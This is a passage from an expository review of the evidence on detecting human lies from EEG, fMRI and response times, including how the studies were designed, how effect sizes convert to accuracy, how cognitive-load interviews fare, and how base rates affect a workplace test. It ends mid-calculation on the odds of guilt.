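About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the EEG shows a negative wave, the N400, which is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. For example, the wave is large when a reader expects "a hot cup of coffee" but reads "a hot cup of whiskers". Some psychologists reasoned that a lie also involves a mismatch, between what people know and what they answer. Vendemia, Buzan and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Preparedness to Deceive on ERP Waveforms in a Two-Stimulus Paradigm*, mention earlier work in which false sentence endings evoked an N400 in people with concealed knowledge.

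Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth but leaves its main words the same, so researchers can use negation to test whether the wave responds to falsehood or only to words that don't fit together. The psychologist Ira Fischler and colleagues did this in 1983 with sentences like the following.

| Sentence | True or false | Do the nouns go together? | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
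| A robin is a bird | True | Yes | Smaller |
| A robin is a vehicle | False | No | Larger |
| A robin is not a bird | False | Yes | Smaller |
| A robin is not a vehicle | True | No | Larger |

With only the first two sentences, the N400 would look like a good marker of falsehood. The last two show that it followed the mismatch between "robin" and "vehicle". Anyone who used it to check statements would accept that a robin is not a bird and reject the true claim that it is not a vehicle. (Some activation probes trained on language models also fail on negated sentences.)

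Vendemia and colleagues separated lying from mismatch in a similar way. Participants read a statement such as "The grass is green", then saw the word "true" or "false" and pressed "agree" or "disagree". The colour of the text indicated whether to lie or answer honestly. If "false" followed this statement, participants had to disagree to be honest and agree to lie. Half of the lies and half of the truths therefore required agreement. In earlier experiments with similar tasks, the N400 had depended on whether the response agreed with the second word, not on whether the participant was lying. Vendemia and colleagues predicted the same result in their experiment.

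The N400 was nevertheless larger for lies in the furniture task, by about 2 microvolts. The same ten words appeared in both conditions, so the words can't explain the difference. Schnuerch and colleagues suggest that students had to suppress the category that a word such as "jacket" brought to mind before they could press the wrong button. They had not predicted this effect, and the earlier wave they had expected over the front of the head did not appear, so their explanation needs a new experiment. Even if it is correct, the larger N400 would be a sign of suppressing a word's obvious meaning, which people also do when they follow an awkward instruction.

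### Why the P300 grows in some tests and shrinks in others

In a CIT, the P300 is larger for the key item than for the alternatives. When people have to replace a true answer with a false one about half the time, the P300 is usually smaller for the false answers. Suchotzki and colleagues found this reduction in their mock-theft experiment, and Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel (2026), in *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, found it in a larger study with preregistered predictions.

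Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues had 114 participants lie about their own plans. A few days before the EEG session, each person rated 168 possibilities, such as getting married or learning an instrument. The researchers picked 17 to 20 that the person strongly wanted and about as many that the person strongly did not want. In some blocks of trials participants reported their real intentions, and in others they reported the opposite. Participants could have made the lying blocks easy by mentally swapping the meanings of the two buttons. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in trials that showed only the word "wanted" or "unwanted", and participants always had to press the matching button on these trials. The positive wave around the moment of response averaged 4.3 microvolts for lies and 6.7 for truths. The researchers call this wave the late positive component (LPC), a term that has been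 used interchangeably with P300.

Leue and Beauducel (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the P3 amplitude in tasks requiring deception*, distinguish two influences that could produce this reversal. On the salience account, the wave grows when an item stands out because it is rare or means something to the person. On the mental-effort account, it shrinks when a demanding task leaves less attention for the item. Holding back the truth while giving another answer acts like a second task. As a rough sketch, the difference between the wave in lie trials and in truth trials is

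ΔP300 = S − E,

where S is the gain from salience and E the loss from effort. In a CIT, the key item is rare and familiar, so S is large, and pressing "no" for every item takes little extra effort. The difference is positive. When lies and truths are equally common and concern the same questions, neither stands out much, so S is close to zero and E makes the difference negative.

The furniture task fits this sketch. Lying in the task required effort, but lies made up only a fifth of the trials, and the LPC was larger for lies (6.9 microvolts) than for truths (2.6). Leue and Beauducel's analysis of 77 results also fits it. Effects were almost twice as large in legal settings, where concealed details stand out, as in social ones, and active lying was associated with a negative effect.

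Still, two opposing influences can explain almost any result after the fact unless researchers estimate at least one of them separately. To do that, they could keep the questions the same and vary only the share of lies. If the account is right, the P300 should be larger for lies than for truths when lies are rare, and smaller when lies are common. Comparing the furniture task with the study of personal plans is a poor substitute, because the two differ in their questions, their timing and how researchers measured the wave.

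The reversal means that neither a large nor a small P300 indicates a lie by itself. Examiners can rely on a large P300 in the CIT because its design keeps effort nearly constant and tests only whether one item stands out. An ordinary interview does not control effort, so a small response could come from a liar who is working hard or from an honest person who finds the question dull.

### Pressing the button

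Within about a tenth of a second of a response, a negative wave can appear over the front and middle of the scalp. Psychologists first noticed it after mistakes, and later found a smaller version after correct responses in tasks where two responses compete. In studies of lying, they call it the medial frontal negativity (MFN). Most interpret it as a sign of conflict between the answer just given and the true answer, which is still active.

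In the study of personal plans, the voltage in this window averaged −0.2 microvolts after lies and 1.6 after truths. The gap was wider for plans that participants wanted than for those they didn't, perhaps because people find it harder to disown something they care about. The gap did not vary reliably with participants' scores for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others.

The test statistic for this difference makes it possible to estimate how many individuals would show it. With one average difference per person, dividing the statistic (F = 58.47) by the number of people and taking the square root gives the average difference in units of its spread between people:

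√(58.47/114) ≈ 0.72.

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 76% of people (Φ(0.72)) would show a more negative wave after lies. About one in four would show the opposite, even though the group difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Results from other studies are mixed. Sai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Does deception involve more cognitive control than truth-telling?*, pooled 32 papers with 1,091 participants. Lying correlated with a larger MFN (r = 0.51), but this figure is based on only seven results. The N2 is a negative wave roughly 200 to 350 milliseconds after the question, and psychologists also link it to conflict. Its correlation with lying was 0.25, based on 32 results.

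Suchotzki and colleagues found the reverse, a larger MFN after truthful answers. They had promised students extra money for hiding which theft they had committed. Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues relay one explanation, that the reward made lying feel like the correct response. If the MFN depends on what a person regards as a mistake, it could be larger after truthful answers in people who are motivated to lie. But Suchotzki's study had only 20 participants, and a more realistic experiment by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses*, found a larger MFN after lies. In that experiment, one person instructed participants to deceive and another tested them, and participants were led to believe that the two did not know about each other.

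Honest answers can also involve conflict. In *Concealing Untrustworthiness*, 30 people looked at faces they had memorised and labelled them trustworthy or untrustworthy, sometimes hiding that a face was untrustworthy. The N2 was more negative both when they hid this and when they truthfully called a face untrustworthy than when they truthfully called a face trustworthy. The wave may therefore have reflected the unpleasant judgement, or reluctance to give it, rather than the lie.

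A different problem with the LPC at the response is timing. In the study of personal plans, truthful answers came on average 826 milliseconds after the words, and lies 1,103 milliseconds after. Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues measured the LPC within 100 milliseconds either side of the button press. For a typical truthful answer, that window begins 726 milliseconds after the words appear, when the P300 they evoke may not have finished. For a typical lie, it begins at 1,003 milliseconds, when more of the P300 should have faded. A slow truthful answer might therefore show a smaller LPC too. Timing can't explain every such result, because Suchotzki and colleagues measured the P300 from the final word of the question and still found it smaller for lies.

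The separate names also make the evidence look more varied than it may be. Besides the MFN and the LPC, Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues examined, at reviewers' suggestion, a positive wave over the front of the head in the last 100 milliseconds before the response, which they interpret as a sign that people are monitoring their goals. All three measurements were between 1.8 and 2.5 microvolts more negative for lies than for truths, and all three fell within 200 milliseconds. A single slow difference spread across the scalp could produce them all, so an examiner might learn little more from combining the three than from using one.

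### Attention, conflict and preparation without a lie

A student who calls a jacket furniture is not deceiving anyone. If the experimenters had told the students to press the opposite button whenever the cross turned blue, without mentioning lying, the students would have seen the same crosses and words and pressed the same buttons. They would still have had to notice a rare signal, prepare for an awkward task and hold back the obvious answer. Psychologists use these processes to explain the P300, the CNV, the N400 and the MFN.

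Alpha power is no more specific to lying. Wu and colleagues found that it fell further after lies than after truths, but they note that it also falls in the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Someone who sees the word "red" in blue ink and says "blue" is telling the truth, but has to resist the easier response of reading the word.

Some liars may have little preparation or conflict to detect. Vendemia and colleagues point out that people may rehearse a lie for days, weeks or even years, until the false answer may come as readily as a true one. In the study of personal plans, the differences in the MFN and the LPC persisted when participants repeated the blocks. But those participants practised for only one session, with blocks of truthful answers in between. A suspect gets much more practice from telling the same story to family, colleagues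 and police.

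## Working-memory load and response time as signs of lying

If lying takes more mental work than telling the truth, as several explanations of these EEG markers assume, it should slow people down or make them worse at anything else they are doing at the same time. Suppose a detective asks a burglar where he was on Tuesday night. The burglar has to keep the break-in in mind without mentioning it. He also has to give a false answer, such as that he was at his brother's flat, and make sure it agrees with what he said last week. An innocent man who was at his brother's flat only has to remember being there.

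### Two accounts of the extra work

The activation-decision-construction-action theory (ADCAT), developed by the psychologist Jeffrey Walczyk and his colleagues, divides lying into four stages. In the activation stage, a question brings the truth from long-term memory into working memory. The person then decides whether to lie, constructs a false answer from what they know, and delivers it while trying to look honest. Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto (2018), in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, add that a liar has to guess at every stage what the other person believes and would expect to hear. The theory predicts that a lie is easier when it has been rehearsed and harder when the true answer is a habit, such as giving one's own name.

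*Deception and Cognitive Load* (Sporer, 2016) starts from Alan Baddeley's model of working memory. That model has separate stores for speech and images, a buffer that combines their contents with material from long-term memory, and a central executive that directs attention and helps control actions. Sporer's own model gives as much weight to truth-telling as to lying. People who lived through an event have many connected memories of it and have often gone over them since, so they answer quickly. Someone who invents the event has to assemble it from general knowledge.

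On this view, lying can be slow even when the liar has no truth to hold back. Sporer describes an experiment in which some participants talked about a driving exam they had taken, while others, who had not yet taken theirs, made one up. Everyone had time to prepare and used about two and a quarter minutes on average. Those who made up an exam still took substantially longer to answer three of four follow-up questions, although the sample was small. They had no real exam to suppress, so they were probably slower because they had no memory to draw on.

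### Remembering shapes while lying

If lying and remembering compete for the same limited store, people should remember less while they lie. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Lie construction affects information storage under high memory load condition*, looked for this with the contralateral delay activity (CDA), an ERP measure of how many visual items someone is holding in working memory. Researchers show shapes on both sides of a screen and ask the person to remember only one side. Each side of the visual field projects mainly to the opposite hemisphere of the brain, so both hemispheres receive similar input, but the one opposite the remembered side has more to store. Subtracting one voltage from the other removes most of what the hemispheres have in common:

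CDA = V<sub>opposite side</sub> − V<sub>same side</sub>.

The difference grows with the number of items a person holds in working memory, so researchers interpret a smaller CDA as a sign that the person has lost some of them.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 22 volunteers saw an arrow pointing to the side they should remember. Its colour signalled whether to answer truthfully or falsely. About half a second after the arrow, four or six shapes appeared on each side for half a second, followed by a blank half-second. Then a single shape appeared on each side, and the volunteers pressed "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the one on the remembered side had been there before. Each person completed 480 trials, half with four shapes and half with six.

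The CDA was smaller when people answered falsely while remembering six shapes, but it did not differ significantly when they were remembering four. Liu and colleagues conclude that people remembering four shapes have enough spare working memory to construct a lie, whereas with six, lying uses some of the memory that was holding the shapes.

The volunteers' answers do not fit this so neatly. Researchers can estimate the number of shapes remembered as

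K = S(H − F),

where S is the number of shapes shown, H is the share of old shapes that people correctly identify as old, and F is the share of new shapes that they wrongly identify as old. With six shapes, K was 4.39 for truthful answers and 4.10 for lies. With four it was 3.65 and 3.41, so the estimate fell at the lower load too, where the CDA had not changed. Liu and colleagues put this down to other processes that affect performance, such as attention and inhibition, and consider the CDA the better measure.

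Lying could lower K without affecting memory if people sometimes forget to reverse their answer. If they forget on a fraction e of the lie trials, H − F is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and so is K. The ratio of K for lies to K for truths is 0.93 at both loads, which gives an e of about 3.3%. One forgotten reversal in every 30 lies would therefore account for the whole drop at both loads.

Slips can't explain the smaller CDA, because Liu and colleagues calculated it only from trials with correct responses. The timing of the measurement is a bigger problem. They measured the CDA from 200 to 1,000 milliseconds after the final shape appeared, when people were also comparing that shape with the ones in memory, working out an answer and getting ready to press a button. Paying attention to a shape on one side also makes activity differ between the hemispheres. Once people have made the comparison, they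 no longer need the other shapes. Someone with an awkward answer to work out may stop holding those shapes in memory sooner, which would shrink the CDA even if they could have held them all.

A better test of whether lying pushes shapes out of memory would be to ask about a second shape straight after the lie. If it does, people should answer the second question less accurately after a lie than after a truthful answer, even when they answer it honestly. An earlier measurement would not settle this, because people can't work out the false answer until they see the final shape.

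### Lies made from true memories

Many liars invent very little. Lo and Tseng (2018), in *Electrophysiological markers of working memory usage as an index for truth-based lies*, cite a study in which 67% of participants built their lies from real experiences, and 86% did so when they knew that an interviewer would check their story. Our burglar might describe a real visit to his brother that happened a week earlier than he claims. Nearly every detail would be true, so he could recall the visit much as an honest man would.

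Lo and Tseng studied a simplified version of this with 27 people, who memorised lists of ten words. After each list, a coloured cue appeared for three seconds, telling them whether to lie or tell the truth, and a second later they saw a word. If the word was from the list, participants said it aloud when telling the truth and said a different word from the list when lying. They could not use the same word for two lies. In one trial in six, the word was new and the correct response was always "didn't see", so participants could prepare a lie but not commit to it.

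Lies took 1,405 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,082 for truthful answers. Participants gave an acceptable answer in 80% of lie trials and 92% of truth trials. When the word was new, participants who had prepared to lie were not significantly slower than the others, so the delay came from producing the lie rather than from intending to lie.

The EEG recordings, usable for 24 people, differed between lies and truths at two points. Between 500 and 900 milliseconds after the cue, the voltage over the front of the head was more negative when people were preparing to lie. Between 300 and 550 milliseconds after the word appeared, the voltage over the front and centre was more positive for lies. Over the back of the head, a sign of recognising the word was equally strong for lies and truths, so a recognition test would not distinguish them. An examiner faces the same difficulty when a suspect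 admits to knowing someone but lies about how.

Participants also took a test of verbal working memory, in which they remembered letters while checking sums. Those who scored higher slowed down less when they lied (r = −0.61), but scores on a similar test with locations on a grid showed no such correlation. A detector based on delay would therefore tend to miss people with good verbal working memory.

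Lo and Tseng suggest that EEG could fill this gap by exposing skilled liars who hardly hesitate. The people who slowed down the least had the largest frontal wave after the word in lie trials (r = −0.43). But when Lo and Tseng used the difference between each person's waves in lie and truth trials, the correlation almost disappeared (r = −0.09). Skilled liars may have larger waves in this task even when they are honest.

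The comparison between lies and truths is also weak because the two tasks differed in more than honesty. An honest participant only had to check that the word on the screen came from the list and read it out, whereas a liar had to search memory for another word and avoid those already used. Anyone asked to name a different word from the list would have to do the same, without lying. The task may also exaggerate the work involved in a lie made from true memories. Accuracy fell from the fourth trial of each list onwards, presumably because participants were running out of words they remembered well, but a burglar could build a false alibi from a single memory of a real evening at his brother's.

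### How much longer lies take

Response time is the simplest way to look for extra mental work in people. (Some researchers use the number of reasoning tokens for a similar purpose in language models.) *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 computerised studies with 3,307 participants. In the studies with average times available, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The standardised effect was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for studies that were probably never published.

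An effect of 1.05 is large, but it is calculated differently from the d in the P300 studies. Each participant both lied and told the truth, and the figure is the average difference between a person's response times when lying and when telling the truth, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences are normally distributed, about 85% of people are slower when they lie. An examiner can use this difference only by also recording comparable answers known to be true.

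Without such a baseline, the examiner has to compare the suspect with other people, some of whom are slow at everything. A person's average times for lies and truths are strongly correlated, typically at r = 0.88 in these studies. Assuming that both sets of times have the same spread, the effect converts to

d = 1.05 × √(2(1 − 0.88)) ≈ 0.51,

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. Even this assumes an average over at least 20 answers of each kind, the minimum for inclusion in the analysis.

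The delay also varies with the test. It averaged 49 milliseconds in concealed information tests and 180 milliseconds in tasks where people sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth about the same questions. No study in the main analysis found that truths took significantly longer. However, Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded one extreme result in which truths did take longer. It came from a test in which only truthful answers could be "yes", and "yes" was the correct response just one time in ten. They had good reason to exclude it, but it illustrates that a response can be slow because it is unusual.

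The delay almost disappears in interviews. Two earlier meta-analyses of interview studies found effect sizes of 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that the researchers in those studies often used stopwatches, recorded few answers and did not ask people to respond quickly. Better equipment could make the timing more precise, but detectives ask most questions only once or twice, and suspects are free to pause before they reply.

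People can also beat the computerised tests by slowing down their truthful answers. Across 17 studies in which participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, the effect fell to 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.43. Nine of the 17 used a test in which people sort statements about themselves into true and false, with the honest and deceptive pairings in separate blocks. This separation makes it easy to slow down for a whole block, so tests that mix lies and truths may be harder to beat than the average suggests.

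### Rehearsed lies and forgotten truths

The evidence on whether practice makes lying easier is mixed. Suchotzki and colleagues call earlier experiments inconclusive, and in their own analysis, studies with more trials did not have smaller effects. But extra trials are a limited test of rehearsal, as were the repeated blocks in the study of personal plans.

Walczyk's group tested prepared stories more directly. Participants watched videos of real crimes and then answered questions truthfully, with unrehearsed lies, or with rehearsed lies. Using response times, eye movements, pupil size and the consistency of the answers, the researchers classified 69% of participants correctly, compared with 33% expected by chance. Truth-tellers' response times fell between those of the other two groups, so a rule that flagged slow answers would probably have missed one kind of liar.

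Honest people can also be slow to answer. In another experiment that Walczyk and colleagues describe, researchers caught people using false identities by asking unexpected questions, such as what their star sign was. People usually know their own sign, but an impostor has to work it out from an invented birthday. The method was 95% accurate, but Walczyk and colleagues note that a truthful person with no interest in astrology might hesitate too. So might a truthful person asked about a colleague's shirt or who sat nearest the door. Sporer adds that old memories are harder to retrieve, which should narrow the gap between liars and truth-tellers. Most experiments, however, ask about something from the same day.

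A good working memory doesn't necessarily make people convincing liars. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) had 400 people argue both for and against their real opinions, in speech and in writing, while others judged which statements were sincere. Scores for working memory, inhibition and task switching did not predict who would be believed when lying. Only abstract reasoning scores did, and only for spoken statements. Because the judges read transcripts of the speech and could not hear pauses, the result doesn't contradict Lo and Tseng's finding about speed. It does suggest that the mental effort of a lie may leave little trace in its wording.

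### Interviews that add load on purpose

Signs of mental effort are faint in ordinary interviews, so the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues proposed in 2006 that interviewers should make them stronger. If lying already uses much of a person's mental capacity, an extra demand should overload liars before truth-tellers. Interviewers can ask people to tell their story in reverse order, keep eye contact, or answer unexpected questions. In one experiment, pairs who had eaten lunch together gave more consistent answers to unexpected questions, and drew more similar sketches of the restaurant, than pairs who were lying about having done so.

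Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, cite two reviews in favour of adding cognitive load to detect lies. One found that added load increased behavioural differences between liars and truth-tellers. The other found that it helped observers tell them apart, although a critique disputes this second finding.

Sporer criticizes one of the best-known experiments, in which people told their stories backwards. The researchers collected 16 measures but reported only the nine that showed the predicted pattern, at least marginally. Liars in the reverse-order group also moved their legs and feet more, although under the load account people who are thinking hard should keep still. Sporer suggests that load leaves liars less able to control signs of nervousness. If so, the technique could still work, but interviewers would again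 be looking for nervousness, which innocent people show too. Telling a story backwards can also introduce errors into honest accounts.

Computerised experiments give a more direct test because they measure separately how load affects truths and lies. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 of these experiments, with 792 participants. The added load included second tasks, time pressure, lack of sleep and questions in a foreign language.

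| | Truths | Lies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Added load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

Load slowed truthful answers and left lies almost unchanged, so the difference in response time between them shrank. Only two of the 21 studies found the increase in this difference that Vrij's proposal predicts, while eight found a significant decrease. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that load interferes with retrieving the true answer. Load may not slow liars more than truth-tellers because, on ADCAT's account, liars are already doing slower work. A second task may even distract them from the strain of the questions.

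It is less clear how much harm load does. The average change was small (−0.18 in standardised units) and came mainly from unpublished studies and studies that used a foreign language. For second tasks alone, which are closest to what Vrij proposed, the change was −0.13, and the confidence interval included zero. The analysis gives stronger evidence that load doesn't widen the gap in response times than that load reliably narrows it. Liu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Lies were slower and less accurate than truths at both loads, and there was no sign that six shapes made the gap wider.

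These experiments may have added too much load or too little. Sánchez and colleagues tried to find the right amount by increasing it in steps. Participants read general-knowledge statements aloud, answered truthfully or falsely whether each was correct, and memorised each statement's last word. The number of words to remember rose from two to five. In the group that received no real brain stimulation, participants who were told to answer truthfully did so every time with two or three words, but only 94% of the time with four or five. Their success at lying did not change reliably. The gap between success at truth-telling and at lying fell from d = 1.47 to 0.47, and no level of load affected only lying.

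That narrowing is suggestive at best. It was found in only 16 people, and the test of whether load affected truths and lies differently was not significant (p = 0.079). Truthful answers started at 100%, so they could only get worse. Everyone also completed the load levels in the same order, so practice at lying may have offset the growing load.

Defenders of these interviews can reply that pressing "yes" or "no" is very different from telling a story. A lying suspect who describes an evening backwards must invent details and keep them consistent, and response times do not measure that. This is a reasonable reply, and Verschuere and colleagues limit their own conclusion to response times. But the worry about honest people applies to stories too, because honest people also need working memory to recall an evening in reverse.

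Walczyk's group tries to deal with this by making honesty easier and lying harder. The examiner first announces the topic, for example the suspect's movements on the night of the crime, so that truthful people can start to remember, although this also gives liars a moment to go over their story. The examiner then asks unexpected questions that need only a word or two in reply, and compares the response times with those for answers known to be true. In one experiment, the procedure classified up to 89% of people correctly. Walczyk's group ran these tests itself, and accepts that rehearsal can still weaken the procedure.

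## Whether brain markers pick out lying and carry over to new people

An effect size describes averages, but an examiner has to judge one person. A brain marker can support that judgment only if it responds to lying itself, rather than to something that often accompanies lying, and also works on people the researchers never recorded. Even then, if liars are rare, most of the people who fail the test may be honest, as in the National Research Council's example of the spies.

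### Lies and selfish choices

Researchers can test whether a brain signal is specific to lying by checking whether it also appears when people do something similar without lying. Lee, Niu and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024), using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as neurons become active. fMRI is much slower than EEG but shows far more precisely where activity changes.

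Participants played a game for money in the scanner. On each trial they saw two ways of dividing a sum with a partner, for example $10 for themselves and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner chose between the two options without seeing the amounts. Participants could send the message "Option A will earn you more money than B" or its opposite, so they had to lie to recommend the option that paid them more. A control game kept the same options and payoffs but changed the messages to "I prefer that you choose option A" or B, which let participants recommend the selfish option without misleading the partner about the money. They recommended it in 61.9% of control trials and in 54.6% of trials where doing so required a lie.

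The researchers excluded seven of their 40 participants, who had made the same choice almost every time in at least one game. They built a predictor that multiplies the activity in each voxel (a small block of the brain image) by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights to the lies and truths of 32 people and tested them on the 33rd, repeating this until each person had been tested. The predictor compared two averaged scans from each person, one of lies and one of truths, and correctly identified which was which for 26 of the 33 people, or 78.8%.

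They then applied the same weights to the control game, in which nobody had to lie. The predictor distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 23 of the 33 people (69.7%), which was not significantly worse than before. It did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from merely selfish choices. Much of what it detected must therefore be common to both games, such as the pull of self-interest or discomfort at treating the partner unfairly.

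An examiner would also face a harder task than the 78.8% suggests. Each scan averaged many choices, and the predictor only had to decide which of two scans showed the lies. For single choices, the AUC was 0.566. The human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, who had no equipment, come out at about 0.56, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

### Removing the selfishness signal

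Lee and colleagues then tried to remove what the two games had in common, with a method they call dual-goal tuning. The predictor has to do well on the deception game and, at the same time, perform at chance on the control game. Let b be the list of voxel weights, and let c record how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfishness in the control game. The predictor's score follows selfishness to the extent that b and c point in the same direction, so the method subtracts that part:

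b′ = b − λ × [(b·c)/(c·c)] × c.

At λ = 1, the new weights have no overlap with c in the data used to calculate c. Lee and colleagues adjusted λ so that the predictor also performed at chance on control data from people it had not been fitted to.

Suppose a brain has only two voxels, the original weights b are (2, 1), and selfish choices raise activity equally in both voxels, so c = (1, 1). Then b·c is 3 and c·c is 2, so the method subtracts 1.5 from each weight, leaving (0.5, −0.5). Selfish choices no longer change the score, but a lie still does if it raises activity in the first voxel more than in the second.

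After this correction, the AUC for distinguishing lies from truths on single trials was 0.560, almost the same as before, and the score no longer tracked selfishness in the control game. The predictor could now also distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, with an AUC of 0.533, which is slightly but significantly better than chance (p = 0.018).

Simpler corrections worked less well. Discarding the voxels that responded to selfishness also discarded information about lying, because the same voxels often responded to both. Labelling every control choice as truthful didn't help much either, since the predictor still scored selfish choices higher than generous ones. After dual-goal tuning, activity in a visual area at the back of the brain no longer predicted lies, while activity in part of the frontal cortex still did to some extent.

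It is unclear what the remaining signal represents, because participants had to work out which message was true in the deception game but not in the control game. Lee and colleagues accept that a signal can pass their control without being unique to deception. The method removes only the confounds that the control task contains. Participants in this game did not fear a false accusation or struggle to recall past events, so each of those confounds would need its own control task.

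### Instructed lies and chosen lies

Most of the EEG experiments described earlier used instructed lies, which hardly count as lies under the traditional definition. Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues (2016) raise the same doubt about fMRI studies in *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing for lawyers. Participants who follow instructions don't decide to deceive and usually have little to lose, whereas a suspect has chosen to lie, perhaps months ago, and may go to prison if the lie fails.

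The tasks can also produce a difference in brain activity that has nothing to do with the false answer. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Jonathan Hakun and others in which the item participants were supposed to lie about evoked extra brain activity whether or not they were lying about it. In several mock-theft experiments, participants took one of two objects and denied taking either. Researchers identified the lies with 71 to 90% accuracy, but participants had also handled the stolen object and presumably remembered it better, so the scans may have picked up recognition, as in a CIT.

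Researchers can answer the objection by letting people decide whether to lie. In 2009 Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton asked people in a scanner to predict coin flips for money, supposedly to test whether they could see into the future. On some trials participants kept their prediction private and reported afterwards whether it had been right, so they could cheat. Nobody could prove that a particular report was false, but the researchers could identify cheats by their improbably high totals. Someone guessing honestly would get 40 or more predictions out of 50 right less than once in 80,000 attempts.

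Among the people whose totals suggested cheating, prefrontal cortex activity rose when they chose to lie, and rose even more when they could have cheated but reported a loss. People in the honest group showed no significant change when they reported a loss. A detector that used prefrontal activity as a sign of lying would therefore have been most likely to flag the suspected cheaters' honest reports of losses as lies.

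Greene and Paxton's experiment and Lee and colleagues' game show that brain activity can differ between honest and dishonest choices that people make freely. These studies address the complaint about choice better than the complaint about stakes, because losing a few dollars is far less serious than a criminal conviction. Lee and colleagues also note that their participants could lie only by choosing one of two prewritten messages.

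When participants choose when to lie, they lie when they want the money, so the desire for money also becomes part of the difference in brain activity between lies and truths. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding at random when a participant lies, but studies of chosen lies need a control like Lee and colleagues' selfish messages.

### Testing on strangers

Even a signal specific to lying may differ from person to person. In *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter, using a public set of EEG recordings from 27 people wearing a five-channel headset. Each person made two recordings of about 75 seconds while looking at images, one under instructions to tell the truth and one under instructions to lie.

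The researchers cut the recordings into two-second windows that started a quarter of a second apart and trained a neural network to label each window as truth or lie. When the same people could appear in both the training and the test data, the network labelled 1,733 of 1,734 test windows correctly (99.94%).

Those windows provide much less evidence than the same number of independent samples would. Each window shares seven-eighths of its data with the next. According to the paper, they all came from six recordings, and every window in a recording has the same label. A network that assigned each recording to the right group would score close to 100% on the windows, and random guessing would get all six recordings right once in 64 attempts on average.

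The score is still surprisingly high. Recognising a person shouldn't help, because each person made one truthful and one lying recording, so a test recording has the opposite label from any recording of the same person in the training data. The paper's figures suggest a possible explanation. For one simplified version of the network, the worst of three runs reportedly got five of six test recordings right. If the other two runs were perfect, the average would be 94.4%, but the paper gives 99.38%. That average and its confidence interval match a worst run of 53 correct recordings out of 54, with the other two runs perfect.

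If the test windows came from all 54 recordings, most of those windows would have overlapped with training windows. The network could then have matched pieces of the same recording without learning anything about lying. Nicolescu and colleagues state that no recording contributed windows to both sets, but they call the 99.94% an optimistic upper bound.

When the researchers trained the same network without any data from the test subjects, it labelled 50% of recordings correctly with two-second windows and 54% with three-second windows. The best of the 20 set-ups they compared used a different network and labelled 36 of 54 recordings correctly (66.7%, 95% confidence interval 53% to 78%). That network had also scored above 99% when the same person's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

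The 66.7% is probably too high as well, because Nicolescu and colleagues chose the threshold for calling a recording a lie using the same 54 recordings they tested it on. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.58. If the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d of about 0.28 and an accuracy of about 56% with a threshold halfway between the two curves. Across the five groups of people the researchers held out, the AUC ranged from 0.32, which is worse than guessing, to 0.88.

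People's EEG differs for many reasons that have nothing to do with honesty, including the shape of the head, the exact position of the electrodes and habitual muscle tension. A network that learns from 27 people has little chance to find out which differences to ignore. (Activation probes often have similar trouble with language models or tasks that were not in their training data.)

The CIT partly avoids this problem because it compares each person's responses only with that same person's other responses. But the examiner still has to assume that recognition enlarges the P300 in suspects as it does in students.

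### What happens when 1,000 people take the test

Suppose a company gives a CIT to 1,000 employees, 50 of whom know the details of a theft because they took part in it. Suppose also that the test achieves d = 1.59, the average for P300 tests in Knappe and colleagues' analysis, and that the examiner puts the threshold halfway between the averages of the two groups. Each average is then d/2 = 0.795 standard deviations from the threshold. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the share of each group on the correct side is

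Φ(0.795) ≈ 0.79.

The test catches about 39 of the 50 guilty employees and misses 11. It also flags about 203 of the 950 innocent ones (21%). Only one in six flagged employees is guilty, even though the test classifies 79% of people correctly.

The same calculation for weaker markers gives worse results.

| Marker | d | Guilty people flagged (of 50) | Innocent people flagged (of 950) | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
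|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 tests, overall average (Knappe and colleagues) | 1.59 | 39 | 203 | 16% |
| P300 tests, mock-crime details (Knappe and colleagues) | 1.11 | 36 | 275 | 11% |
| Wearable EEG on unseen people (Nicolescu and colleagues) | 0.28 | 28 | 422 | 6% |

If an employee failed the wearable EEG test, the estimated chance that they were guilty would barely change from 5%, the share of all employees who were guilty.

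As with the spies, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the guilty. At d = 1.59, a threshold that only 1% of innocent employees fail would flag about 10 of them and 12 of the 50 thieves, while the other 38 thieves would pass. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on what happens to people who fail. A company that only wants to know whom to interview next may accept many false alarms, but one that plans to dismiss the people who fail should not.

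The proportion of guilty people matters as much as the threshold. In terms of odds,

odds of guilt after failing = odds before × (share of guilty who fail / share of innocent who fail).

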